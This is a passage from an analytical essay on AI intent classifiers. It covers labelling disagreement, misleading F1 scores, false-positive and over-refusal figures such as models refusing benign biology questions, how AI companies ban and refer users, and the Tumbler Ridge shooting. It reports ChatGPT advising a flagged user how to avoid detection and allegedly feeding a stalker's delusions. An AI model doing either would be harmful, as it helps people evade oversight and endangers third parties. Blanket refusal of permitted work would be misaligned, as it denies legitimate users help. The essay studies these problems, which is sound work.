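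In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, write neutral questions and two possible motives for each. For example, someone who asks how to make fire without matches is either preparing for a camping trip or wants to destroy evidence of a crime. Six annotators read each question together with one motive and labelled it benign, malicious or ambiguous.

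The annotators' codebook defines a malicious request as one with a harmful purpose, but its examples mostly describe the content requested, such as offensive language or private information. Annotators are instructed to consider both the likely intent and the possible consequences, and a request need not be extremely harmful to qualify. One annotator could therefore label a request "malicious" because of what the user wants, and another because of what the answer might lead to. The label also covers much more than an aim to cause serious harm.

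The six annotators had trouble agreeing even though they could read the motive. Zheng and colleagues required at least five of them to agree, and only 45 of 280 questions qualified. The annotators probably agreed on a larger share of individual motives, since a question needed both a clear benign motive and a clear malicious one to qualify.

Each of the 45 questions appears twice with identical wording, once with a benign motive and once with a malicious one, so a classifier that read only the question would be right exactly half the time.

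Zheng and colleagues wanted clear cases because they were studying how people react to refusals. A classifier benchmark with only clear cases would inflate scores by leaving out the requests that people also find difficult.

*Paved with True Intents* deliberately kept difficult prompts, and its student annotators agreed only moderately. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.55, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If each annotator called half of the prompts harmful, they would have agreed on about 78% of them. The students also disagreed with the collection's original labels on 27.5% of the prompts. They judged 15.2% of all prompts harmful despite a safe label, and the reverse was true for 12.3%.

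Agreement would be higher on ordinary prompts. The new labels also seem better than the original ones, because a model trained on them scored slightly higher on other benchmarks (0.811) than one trained on the originals (0.800). But if careful readers disagree this often about difficult prompts, a small difference between two classifiers' scores on such prompts means little.

The students had instructions to infer the aim from the prompt alone and to assume nothing about the user's real motives beyond what the text supports. This is a sensible rule for consistent labelling, but the resulting labels can be poor evidence of malicious intent. For example, a prompt asking for an insult for someone with a hairy back is labelled "Completely Harmful", and a classifier that reproduced this label would only have recognised a rude request.

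Even with training and expert supervision, annotators often disagree about intent. *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection* (Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,600 news articles labelled by trained annotators and expert supervisors. Before discussing their answers, they agreed about 85% of the time on whether an article was credible, but only 65% of the time on its malicious intent. Labelling intent was harder partly because they could choose any combination of five aims, such as undermining public institutions or promoting anti-scientific views. Further review and discussion raised agreement above 95%, but gave the annotators no new information about what the articles' writers wanted.

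Copty and colleagues avoided having to guess intent by choosing each interaction's label, such as malicious, before GPT-5.4 wrote the interaction to match. Researchers in some deception experiments likewise know who lied because they gave the instructions, but here a language model took the participants' place. A second model rejected interactions that did not fit their labels well enough, and a manual check of 100 of the rest found 98% correctly labelled. This filter would also tend to remove interactions in which the attackers hid their aims best.

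### What an F1 score hides

F1 combines sensitivity with the positive predictive value:

F1 = 2 × true flags / (2 × true flags + false flags + missed cases)

The F1 formula leaves out the harmless texts that the classifier correctly ignored. But a test with more harmless texts produces more false flags, so the same classifier gets a lower F1 when harmful texts are rarer.

The table shows four invented classifiers. All of them score 0.80 on a test in which half of the texts are malicious.

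| Sensitivity | False positive rate | Flags that are right at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 | Flags that are right at a base rate of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| 80% | 20% | 0.4% | 0.004% |
| 70% | 5% | 1.4% | 0.014% |
| 67% | 0.1% | 40% | 0.7% |

At a base rate of one in 1,000, a flag from the last classifier is about 200 times as likely to be correct as one from the first. A company that saw only the F1 scores would have no reason to prefer the last classifier.

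Published results can shrink in the same way. Copty and colleagues also tested programs that look for successful attacks after an agent has finished a task. They used about 10,500 simulated runs, of which about 24% contained a successful attack. Software checked whether the attacker's goal had been carried out, so nobody had to interpret intent. AlignmentCheck, an existing monitor, achieved an F1 of 93.5%, and 95.9% of its flags were correct.

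These figures imply that AlignmentCheck wrongly flagged about 1.2% of the other runs. If only one run in 1,000 contained a successful attack, about 7% of its flags would be right. The profile-based monitor caught slightly more attacks, but at that rate the share of its flags that were right would fall from 75.9% in the test to about 1%. A higher cut-off might improve that figure, since the monitor was better overall than AlignmentCheck at ranking runs by how suspicious they were.

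Studies also calculate F1 differently. *Paved with True Intents* reports an F1 of 0.652 for WildGuard on ToxicChat, a collection of real requests to a chatbot, while Guo and colleagues report 0.932. The first figure is the F1 for the harmful class only, and the second is the average of the F1 scores for harmful and safe texts, weighted by how common each is.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 65 of them and wrongly flags 35 safe ones. Its F1 is 0.65 for harmful requests and 0.96 for safe ones, so its weighted F1 is 0.93. Even a program that never flagged anything would have a weighted F1 of 0.85. The weighting probably explains most of the gap between WildGuard's two scores, although the studies may also have used different versions of the benchmark.

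### False alarms on live traffic

Developers can also measure how often a classifier interrupts real users. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), an earlier version of Anthropic's system for blocking jailbreaks refused 0.38% of production traffic. That refusal rate and the computing power the system required limited its use. The new version refuses 0.05%.

Both figures count all refusals, including correct ones, so they are not quite false positive rates. But if dangerous requests are very rare, the difference is small. Out of a million requests, the new version would refuse about 500. If ten of those million were dangerous and it refused all ten, 2% of its refusals would be correct.

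Claude Fable 5's safeguards interrupted more people when Anthropic released the model in 2026. They can pass requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a less capable model. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* gives Anthropic's estimate that this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the independent tester Vals AI found the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. It refused about 35% of the tasks on a benchmark of long tasks for AI agents.

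These figures are compatible because most people never ask a chatbot about biology, so the average rate can be low even if the rate for one profession is very high. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company expected many false positives among legitimate biology users but accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. Anthropic later reported that Fable 5.1 had fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of another model, Opus 5.

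The biology classifiers look for particular tasks and harmful answers, so they judge content more than intent.

### Harmless requests and the people who make them

Researchers can test whether a classifier responds to more than a request's topic by pairing harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports such a test of detectors that read a model's internal activity as it processes a request. With cut-offs chosen on other data, the main detectors blocked most of the harmless requests. Some alternative classifiers blocked fewer of them but missed many harmful ones. Even at a separate reference cut-off, detectors blocked 9 to 18 of 70 harmless requests (13% to 26%). A low rate of false blocking on one benchmark did not carry over to harmless requests that shared a topic with harmful ones.

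Models can also be overcautious without a separate classifier. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested several models on screening stand-ins for biological sequences, 100 representing toxins and 100 benign. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 57 of the toxins and 37 of the benign sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 71 toxins and 18 benign sequences, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. If a company treated a refusal as a flag, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.5 for Sonnet and 3.9 for Opus.

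A classifier may also wrongly flag some groups more often than others. Suppose that it wrongly flags 1% of people who write standard English and 5% of those who write in another dialect, and that the second group makes up a tenth of users. The overall rate is only 1.4%, but the second group receives more than a third of the false flags.

Benchmarks often can't reveal this kind of gap. *Paved with True Intents* uses only English prompts. Guo and colleagues include a benchmark of fairness-sensitive prompts, on which the classifiers scored between 0.868 and 0.935. But a single score for each classifier doesn't show whether it treated any group worse. A developer would need to compare false positive rates between groups to find out.

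*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) examines languages with little training text. An adjustment that made models refuse more harmful requests also made them refuse some harmless ones. The harmless requests they refused tended to be closer to the cut-off than those they still answered. Tuning a system to catch more harmful requests in such a language could therefore make it less useful to ordinary speakers.

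Users' statements about themselves can also affect whether models help them. Zheng and colleagues gave nine older models their neutral questions with a benign motive, a malicious motive and no motive. The models often helped when the stated motive was benign but refused when it was malicious. An honest user who gives no reason could therefore get less help than someone who lies convincingly about their motive.

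### Judging the answer instead of the user

A company can avoid some of these problems by relying less on intent. Yuan and colleagues propose a training method called safe-completions, which teaches a model to be as helpful as it can without giving dangerous information, whether the request sounds innocent or hostile.

During training, each answer gets a score from 0 to 1 for safety and another for helpfulness, and the model's reward is the product of the two. For example, a detailed answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness but 0.2 for safety gets a reward of 0.18, while a more general answer that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety gets 0.6. A bare refusal gets a low reward because it is safe but unhelpful, but a refusal that gives a reason and suggests a safe alternative can score well.

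Yuan and colleagues used a model to sort their test prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious. The model read the conversation up to the user's last message and scored that message 0 if the intent was definitely benign, 1 if it was unclear and 2 if it was definitely malicious. A request for a historical description from someone who wants a usable bomb recipe would score 1. A middle level is better than forcing every request into one of two categories, but the results still depend on how the model distinguishes definite from unclear intent.

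The researchers tested two pairs of models on about 9,000 anonymised prompts from ChatGPT. The models in the first pair differed only in whether their safety training used refusals or safe-completions. The second pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, released models that also differed in many other ways.

In the first pair, safe-completions made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious prompts. Answers counted as safe also became more helpful, especially on malicious prompts, where the gain was more than one point on a four-point scale. However, the model gave slightly more unsafe answers to malicious prompts about illegal activities.

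In the second pair, GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by nine percentage points on dual-use prompts and ten on malicious ones. Its unsafe answers also tended to be less dangerous. On 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Some of this improvement may reflect a more capable model.

A language model graded these answers, so the researchers also asked people to compare answers to 2,000 of the prompts. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's policy. In the first pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, and 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

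Zheng and colleagues' experiment also suggests that users would prefer partial answers to flat refusals. They asked 480 people to imagine having a benign or malicious motive and to rate a chatbot's answers. General information without usable details provoked less than half as much negative reaction as a flat refusal. But the partial answers were deliberately vague, and the chatbot never said it had left anything out, which could mislead an honest user. OpenAI's method, by contrast, rewards the model for being open about what it won't provide.

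Safe-completions have a drawback too, because they withhold dangerous details from people with a good reason to want them. When the researchers gave GPT-5 the technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic material, it withheld the figures and recommended consulting manufacturers' data and a licensed professional, and it would presumably have given a licensed professional the same answer.

The method also doesn't help a company find dangerous users. Someone planning an attack gets a safe answer and can return the next day, perhaps with a harmless-looking question about another part of the plan. The tests graded individual answers, so they don't show how well the method stops someone who spreads a plan across several questions.

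Sometimes the danger of a request depends almost entirely on the user's purpose. A train timetable, for example, is harmless unless the user has just said they plan to follow a former partner home. In such cases, OpenAI still relies on its exception for users who say they intend harm.

For most other requests, however, mistakes do less harm to innocent users when a company judges the answer rather than the user's intent. These users may lose some technical detail, whereas a company that misjudges their intent might close their account.

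## What AI companies do with flagged users

When OpenAI bans an account over violence, it usually doesn't involve anyone but the user, though in rarer cases it goes to the police. It explained how it decides in *Our commitment to community safety*, published in late April 2026. The families of seven Tumbler Ridge victims sued the company that same month.

### From a flag to a police report

At OpenAI, software flags a conversation and a trained employee then reads it in context. The employee has to judge whether the user broke the company's rules and whether the user may go on to commit violence. The transcript is often enough to decide the first question, but it gives only limited evidence about the second.

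If the user has committed what OpenAI calls a bannable offence, the company aims to close the account at once. It may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop them opening new ones. The user can appeal, and OpenAI then reviews its decision.

OpenAI sends cases with signs of serious real-world harm to a deeper investigation, where staff assess the risk "using structured criteria". OpenAI's post doesn't list these criteria or report how consistently staff apply them. Fixed criteria probably make two investigators more likely to agree, but TSA also had a points system and had never tested whether the points indicated malicious intent.

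OpenAI notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI doesn't require the user to have named a target, a weapon and a date, since people can plan an attack without telling a chatbot all of it. That is sensible, but it leaves "imminent" with little fixed meaning, because an investigator who doesn't know when an attack would happen can hardly know that it will happen soon.

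Some of OpenAI's options are milder than calling the police. When staff see signs of acute distress in a teenager, the company may notify parents who have linked their account to the teenager's. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that since July 2026 OpenAI has also alerted these parents when it closes the teenager's account over violence. A parent can talk to the teenager the same evening and probably already knows whether the teenager writes horror stories.

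Anthropic has also reported users to the police. One was the Florida woman who, according to Wilkins, now faces a second-degree felony charge. Brinsa (2026) describes another case in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, in which a San Francisco user allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. Brinsa counts two reports within six weeks and objects that Anthropic has published no threshold for either. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would treat a threat against a stranger the same way as a threat against its chief executive.

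### What the ban figures count

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The company received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* covers child-safety reports and government requests for the same six months, but has no totals for bans or appeals.

The 11.4 million figure covers more than malicious users. *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* explains that Anthropic also bans people for breaking its terms of service or for creating an account in a country it doesn't serve. The total counts a student who signed up from the wrong country the same as someone who asked for help with a bomb, and Anthropic doesn't break it down.

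The number of bans has also grown very fast. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) gives 690,000 bans for the first half of 2025, and Anthropic reported 1.45 million for the second half. Part of that rise may come from a wider definition, because the earlier page mentioned only breaches of the usage policy, while the later one added the terms of service and the rules on supported regions. The definition then stayed the same, but bans rose almost eightfold in the next half-year. More users, new detection software or bulk registration of fake accounts seem likelier explanations than a similar rise in the number of dangerous users.

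Successful appeals grew even faster. Anthropic reversed 3.3% of appealed bans in the second half of 2025 and 10.6% in the first half of 2026. Its staff may have made more mistakes when banning people, or become more lenient on appeal (human reviewers' standards do drift). Another possibility is that one faulty detector produced a large batch of wrongful bans.

These figures don't give an error rate for bans in general. If everyone who didn't appeal deserved the ban and every appeal reached the right result, the 42,000 reversals would be the only wrongful bans, about 0.4% of the total. If the people who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, there would be about 1.2 million wrongful bans. The true number is probably in between. An innocent user has more reason to appeal than a spammer with 1,000 fake accounts, but many innocent users will sign up with a competitor instead.

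### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The company found the account through systems that detect misuse "in furtherance of violent activities", according to The Star's *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (2026). Vennavally-Rao's *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that some of OpenAI's safety staff wanted to alert the police, but the company decided against it. OpenAI has said that it sets a very high bar for involving the police and that this user's activity didn't meet it (The Express Tribune, 2026).

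On 10 February 2026, the account holder, by then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five children and an educator at the local secondary school before killing herself. The Government of British Columbia (2026) counts 27 wounded.

She had kept using ChatGPT through a second account. Mark Follman, a journalist at *Mother Jones*, has read large parts of both accounts. According to Vennavally-Rao's interview with Follman, the accounts contained long fantasies about mass killings, discussions of firearms and explosives, and violent images she had uploaded. Follman also reports that ChatGPT explained to her why OpenAI had flagged the first account and gave advice on avoiding another flag.

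OpenAI has not told Follman whether its systems ever flagged the second account. If they did, a reviewer may have dismissed the flag or never got to it. If they didn't, the software failed to detect a user whose earlier account it had flagged, and that problem would need a different fix.

#### The new criteria

About two weeks after the attack, O'Leary told the Canadian government that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible and would now report the June 2025 account to the police. She wrote that the company had worked with outside experts on the criteria "several months ago", so the revision apparently began before the attack, but it did not lead anyone to report the account in time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised to the town for the company's silence.

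#### The lawsuits

The parents of a critically wounded girl filed the first claim in British Columbia's Supreme Court in March (Fortune, 2026). They alleged that OpenAI had "specific knowledge" that the user was planning a mass attack. The families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in the United States in April. On 2 September, students, teachers and a principal who had been at the school filed 30 more complaints in a San Francisco federal court (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

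British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said OpenAI had caused the September lawsuits by leaving mediation, according to *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026). The province also sued OpenAI in California later that month, accusing it of failing to warn the police, according to *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Alleged Role in Deadly Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (Blake, 2026).

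The plaintiffs and OpenAI agree on some of the facts but not on who made the decision or why.

| | What plaintiffs allege | What OpenAI has said |
|---|---|---|
| The flag | OpenAI's systems flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning" | Its systems found violent misuse, and it banned the account |
| The threat | Reviewers found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police | The activity did not show credible or imminent planning |
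| The decision | The global affairs team under Chris Lehane overruled the reviewers, and Altman approved | Lehane had no part in the decision, and the investigators don't report to him |
| The motive | Executives put the company's image first | Politics and public relations played no part |
| The second account | The user went on talking to ChatGPT after the ban | It did not know of the account until after the attack |

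The allegation about Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, is the least certain. In the complaint that Bond quotes, the plaintiffs make it "on information and belief", meaning that they believe it but don't know it first-hand. They also leave open whether Lehane or someone under him made the decision. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the claim about Lehane "absolutely false". Whether the reviewers recommended a referral matters more for judging the screen, but the parts of Kwon's statement that Bond quotes don't address that.

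No court has settled these claims. Lee (2026), a lawyer, writes in *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part* that the province's planned suit relies on a new legal theory and faces real obstacles.

### What one attack can show

OpenAI's software flagged the user's first account eight months before the attack, so as far as anyone knows, it worked on that account. Staff reportedly disagreed about whether to act on the flag. The problems came later, when the company decided against a referral and then failed to keep the user out.

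We can't tell from the Tumbler Ridge case how strong a warning the flag was, because that depends on how many other conversations looked equally alarming in June 2025 and what became of the people who wrote them. If OpenAI banned 20 similar accounts that year and one of their owners became a killer, the share is 5%, but if it banned 20,000, the share is 0.005%.

Reporters, lawyers and ministers all examined this account because of the attack. Statisticians call this selection on the outcome. If a teenager writes about shootings for a week and then loses interest, nobody sues over the chat logs, so they stay private. Studying known attackers can show how many of them a company had flagged, but not how many flagged users go on to attack.

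Hindsight makes the problem worse, because people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. A violent scenario that might have passed for fiction in June 2025 now looks like a rehearsal, and a juror who reads it will know about the attack. O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would refer the account today has the same weakness, because she wrote it after the attack. Looser criteria would presumably also catch many accounts whose owners never hurt anyone, and she gave no estimate of how many.

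The reviewers' opinion in June 2025 would be much better evidence, since they formed it before anyone knew the outcome. If they did recommend calling the police, they were right about this user. But we'd also need to know how many other referrals they recommended that year and how those turned out, because a team that wanted to report every gun fantasy would also have been right about this user.

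In March 2026, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, told OpenAI's Sam Altman to re-examine every message the company had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the police (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). The result would show how many people OpenAI did not report under its old criteria but would report under its new ones. By April, Canada's AI safety institute also had access to OpenAI's protocols and was writing a report (meadowlakeNOW, 2026, *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*).

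It is also unclear whether a referral to the police in June 2025 would have prevented the attack. The police had already visited the attacker's home several times over mental health concerns, and had once seized firearms there, which they later returned to the lawful owner. A report from OpenAI would have given them another, independent warning sign, but the attack happened despite what they already knew.

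Another lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's reviewers wrongly cleared a user. A woman says ChatGPT encouraged her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him produce false clinical reports about her, which he sent to her family and clients (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI's tools had flagged his account over "mass casualty weapons", and the company suspended it but restored it after human review, according to IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her*. According to the suit, police later arrested him, and he faces charges including communicating bomb threats.

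If the allegations are true, this was a serious mistake. But it became public only because of what the man later did. If reviewers had also restored 499 similar accounts whose users did no harm, none of those users would have made the news.

### More than 200 referrals

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed in a post called "Community safety report and new protections for teens" that it had made more than 200 police referrals between July and September. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI did not say how many of them led to arrests or charges, which countries they went to, how many involved a threat to a particular person, or how the total compared with earlier quarters.

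ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). So OpenAI referred roughly one user in 4.5 million over the quarter, or about two a day. That is few enough for staff to investigate each case properly. It also suggests a demanding standard, which may mean that a high share of referrals are correct but many cases are missed. OpenAI hasn't said how many initial flags there were, so we can't tell how much the review stages filtered out.

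OpenAI also says its referrals help to disrupt violent plots. In support, it links to two news reports, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and one about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. According to Rijo, the farmer allegedly spent two months talking to ChatGPT about killing his son, who was eight, and about attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. Correio Braziliense's *IA leva homem à prisão por tramar assassinato* (2026) reports that his alleged motive was to avoid child support.

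The farmer was arrested in June, so his case can't be one of the roughly 200 referrals that OpenAI counted for July to September. He spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is right, the omission is serious, because a violent sentence that a user writes unprompted means something different from one written in answer to the chatbot's question about what a character does next.

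OECD's *ChatGPT Alerts Authorities to Suspected Child Harm Plot in Brazil* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, credits the arrest with preventing potential harm. The arrest may well have done so, but the lack of an attack doesn't prove it, because there would also have been no attack if the plot was a fantasy that nobody would have acted on.

Police findings are more informative. In the Florida murder-threat case, detectives compared the man's ChatGPT logs with texts he had sent to his former girlfriend and found the same pattern in both. They judged the threat credible and arrested him only after making this comparison, about six days after the FBI had passed on the logs, according to 爱范儿's *第一个被AI报警抓进去的人* (2026).

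OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026. According to Rijo, the company has promised "relevant data" but hasn't committed to particular figures. The following figures would make it possible to judge the referrals.

| Figure | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Accounts flagged for violence, and how many reviewers dismissed, banned or escalated | How much each stage filters out |
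| Referrals by country and type of threat | Whether one total mixes stalking with planned mass attacks |
| What the police found, such as a weapon, a target, threats sent elsewhere or nothing | How often a referral was right |
| Referrals that led the police to the wrong person or a harmless one | The cost to innocent users |
| Serious violence by users whom OpenAI had flagged but not referred | What the reviewers missed |
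| Serious violence by users whom OpenAI had never flagged | What the software missed |
| Time from the first flag to the referral | Whether the police heard early enough to act |

Arrests would be a poor substitute for the third figure. TSA's 365 arrests over two years provided almost no information about terrorism. The police may also find a real danger and deal with it without arresting anyone, for example by taking away a suicidal man's guns.

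OpenAI may not be able to supply all of these figures. It can count its own flags and bans, but it depends on the police to tell it what they found. TSA rarely heard back from the agencies it referred cases to, and the Brazilian referral passed through the FBI and a ministry before it reached local officers. Figures on violence by users OpenAI never flagged will be the hardest to get, because the company would have to match attackers' names with accounts that may not carry a real name.

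The October post also announced restrictions that don't rely on intent. For example, ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks whatever the user's age or "reason for asking", according to Constantin. This will frustrate some historians, but it doesn't require anyone to judge which users are dangerous.

### Where the evidence is firmer

OpenAI sent 126,597 reports of suspected child sexual exploitation to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States, in the first half of 2026, according to its transparency page. That is around 300 times as many per quarter as OpenAI's police referrals over violence, but the two kinds of report are based on very different evidence.

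Anthropic's figures help explain the difference. It made 15,079 reports in the same six months, and 12,614 of them came from hash matching. The company computes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, for each image a user uploads and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images. A match means the user almost certainly uploaded a copy of a listed image, so the company doesn't have to predict what the user will do or work out what a sentence meant. Possessing the image is normally a crime in itself.

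Another 2,018 reports came from a classifier that detects abuse images not yet on the list. It can make mistakes, but a trained person can check the image. Only 193 reports, about 1%, concerned grooming, trafficking or an imminent risk to a child. These most resemble reports about planned violence, because staff may have to judge a person's aims from a conversation.

Even a perfect match doesn't show why somebody uploaded an image, and the totals count reports, not confirmed crimes. The totals still deserve more confidence than the same number of reports about violent intent would. US law requires online services to report apparent child abuse material once they know about it, so a company has much less discretion over reporting it than over reporting a violent chat.

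Companies can also look for evidence beyond a single conversation when they investigate coordinated operations, such as an influence campaign or a hacking group. Anthropic publishes reports on the malicious actors and attack patterns that its investigators find. Suppose 30 accounts ask a chatbot for comments praising the same politician. An investigator can check whether the accounts share payment details or log in at the same times, and whether the comments then appear on social media under invented names. Each of these checks could prove the suspicion wrong. A company may have nothing to check outside the chat when a lone user describes a killing.

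The investigator also has the easier task of working out what the accounts are doing together. A company can close a network of fake accounts without knowing what any one employee in the office behind it believes or intends. Investigators can still make mistakes, for instance when real supporters of the politician share a campaign office and its internet connection. Companies publish the cases their investigators managed to prove, so the published cases don't show how many other suspicions were never proved.

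Sometimes the police suspect a user first. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 government requests for the content of users' accounts and disclosed data in 62 cases. It also received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in one. An officer with a suspect already has some reason for suspicion from outside the chat, so a threatening message in that person's account is stronger evidence of malicious intent than the same message in one of 900 million other accounts.

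### Wrongful reports and a duty to report

Anthropic's 42,000 reversals show that wrongful bans are common, at least in absolute numbers. Wrongful police visits are much harder to count. Officers may not tell the person they visit who made the report, and neither OpenAI's total nor its two examples show how many visits turned up nothing. So a lack of well-known cases is weak evidence that such visits are rare.

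Critics worry most about users in a mental health crisis. Futurism reports objections that armed officers, who often have little training in calming people down, can make such a crisis worse. It mentions a man whom police killed while he was in a psychotic state linked to an AI chatbot. This risk is a reason to treat a police visit to a distressed but harmless person as a serious harm, and to contact a relative or a crisis service first when the danger isn't immediate.

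In Canada, most of the pressure since the attack has been for more reporting. The Government of British Columbia (2026) asked Ottawa for "clear reporting thresholds" for every AI company. Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, urged two federal ministers to bring chatbots under a planned online harms law. BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports that the justice minister threatened legislation unless OpenAI quickly changed its approach. *BC government suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge mass school shooting* (Omid, 2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, was still calling for national safeguards when the province sued in September.

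Supporters of a legal duty have a good argument for not leaving the threshold to AI companies. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining these safety systems are "the same people who make money" from them. A common rule would at least mean that companies treated the same threat the same way, whichever chatbot it was typed into.

But a duty to report could also make referrals less accurate. A company that fails to report an attacker may face dozens of lawsuits, while an innocent person visited by the police may never find out that the company reported them. It is then safer for the company to report more people, including many it would otherwise have judged harmless. A law that punished only missed reports would strengthen that incentive. A better law might also require companies to say what evidence they had, hand over both sides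 of the conversation, and publish what the police found. Legislators would still have to set the threshold for reporting by weighing the harm of a wrongful visit against the harm of a missed attack, without knowing how often referrals are right.

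## Validity standards for AI intent classifiers

Legislators who want AI companies to report more users need a way to tell a good classifier from a bad one. Educational testing, forensic science and medicine already have rules for this, and most of those rules also apply to AI intent classifiers.

### What other fields require

*Validity* is the opening chapter of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the American Psychological Association (APA) publishes with two educational research bodies. It defines validity as how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a particular use, and it rejects the phrase "the validity of the test". For example, a maths exam can be good evidence that a pupil has learned the curriculum but poor evidence that the pupil will cope at university.

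APA makes developers responsible for validating a test for the uses they intend, but anyone who puts it to a new use has to supply evidence that it is valid for that use. So if a company buys a classifier built to block abusive messages and uses it to pick accounts to report to the police, the company has to validate that use itself.

A test can also measure too little or too much. An intent classifier trained only on open threats measures too little, because it misses a malicious person who asks practical questions without threatening anyone. A classifier that reacts to violent vocabulary or to a dialect measures too much, because its results then depend on things other than intent.

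President Obama's council of science advisers (PCAST) proposed similar standards for forensic science. Its report *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) distinguishes foundational validity from validity as applied. A method has foundational validity if several research groups have tested it under realistic conditions and found it consistent and accurate enough for its purpose. It has validity as applied if the examiner in a particular case can use it reliably and actually did so. To meet both standards, an AI company would have to show that it is possible to infer violent plans from chat logs, and that its current classifier and reviewers can do so with its own users.

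When a method depends on human judgment, PCAST requires "black-box studies", in which many examiners judge many cases with known answers and researchers count the mistakes. Examiners' experience and certification are no substitute for these studies. In 2002 the FBI used DNA to recheck hairs that its examiners had matched under a microscope, and found that 11% of the matches paired hairs from different people.

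The FBI (2016) objected that PCAST had made up its own criteria without showing that scientists generally accepted them. People can reasonably disagree about how many studies are enough, but it is hard to see how anyone could know an examiner's error rate without counting errors.

*Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer* describes three medical standards for reporting or assessing studies of tests and prediction models. STARD 2015 asks researchers to define both the new test and the reference test they compare it with, and recommends a diagram showing what happened to the patients. TRIPOD+AI covers reports on prediction models, and PROBAST+AI helps readers judge how biased a study is likely to be. An AI company could draw a STARD-style diagram that follows accounts from screening through flags, reviews, bans and referrals to known outcomes, which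 would make an inaccurate classifier easier to spot.

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) examine systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and make decisions about the person based on that prediction. They found 47 examples, studied eight closely and identified seven recurring flaws. They argue that any such system should count as illegitimate until its developer explains how it avoids these flaws.

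They picked the eight for their impact, so the sample can't show how common the flaws are in general. But their default is reasonable for a classifier that predicts violence, since the company holds nearly all the data needed to test it. The default is much less compelling for a classifier that checks whether an answer contains a weapons recipe, because that classifier makes no prediction about the user.

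### Why a good benchmark score isn't enough

AI developers often rely on benchmarks. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of 445 articles about benchmarks found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks to see whether benchmarks for the same concept ranked the models in a similar order. Benchmarks for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content often ranked them differently. In one analysis, whether two benchmarks shared a scoring format predicted how similar their rankings were about twice as strongly as whether they were meant to measure the same concept. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

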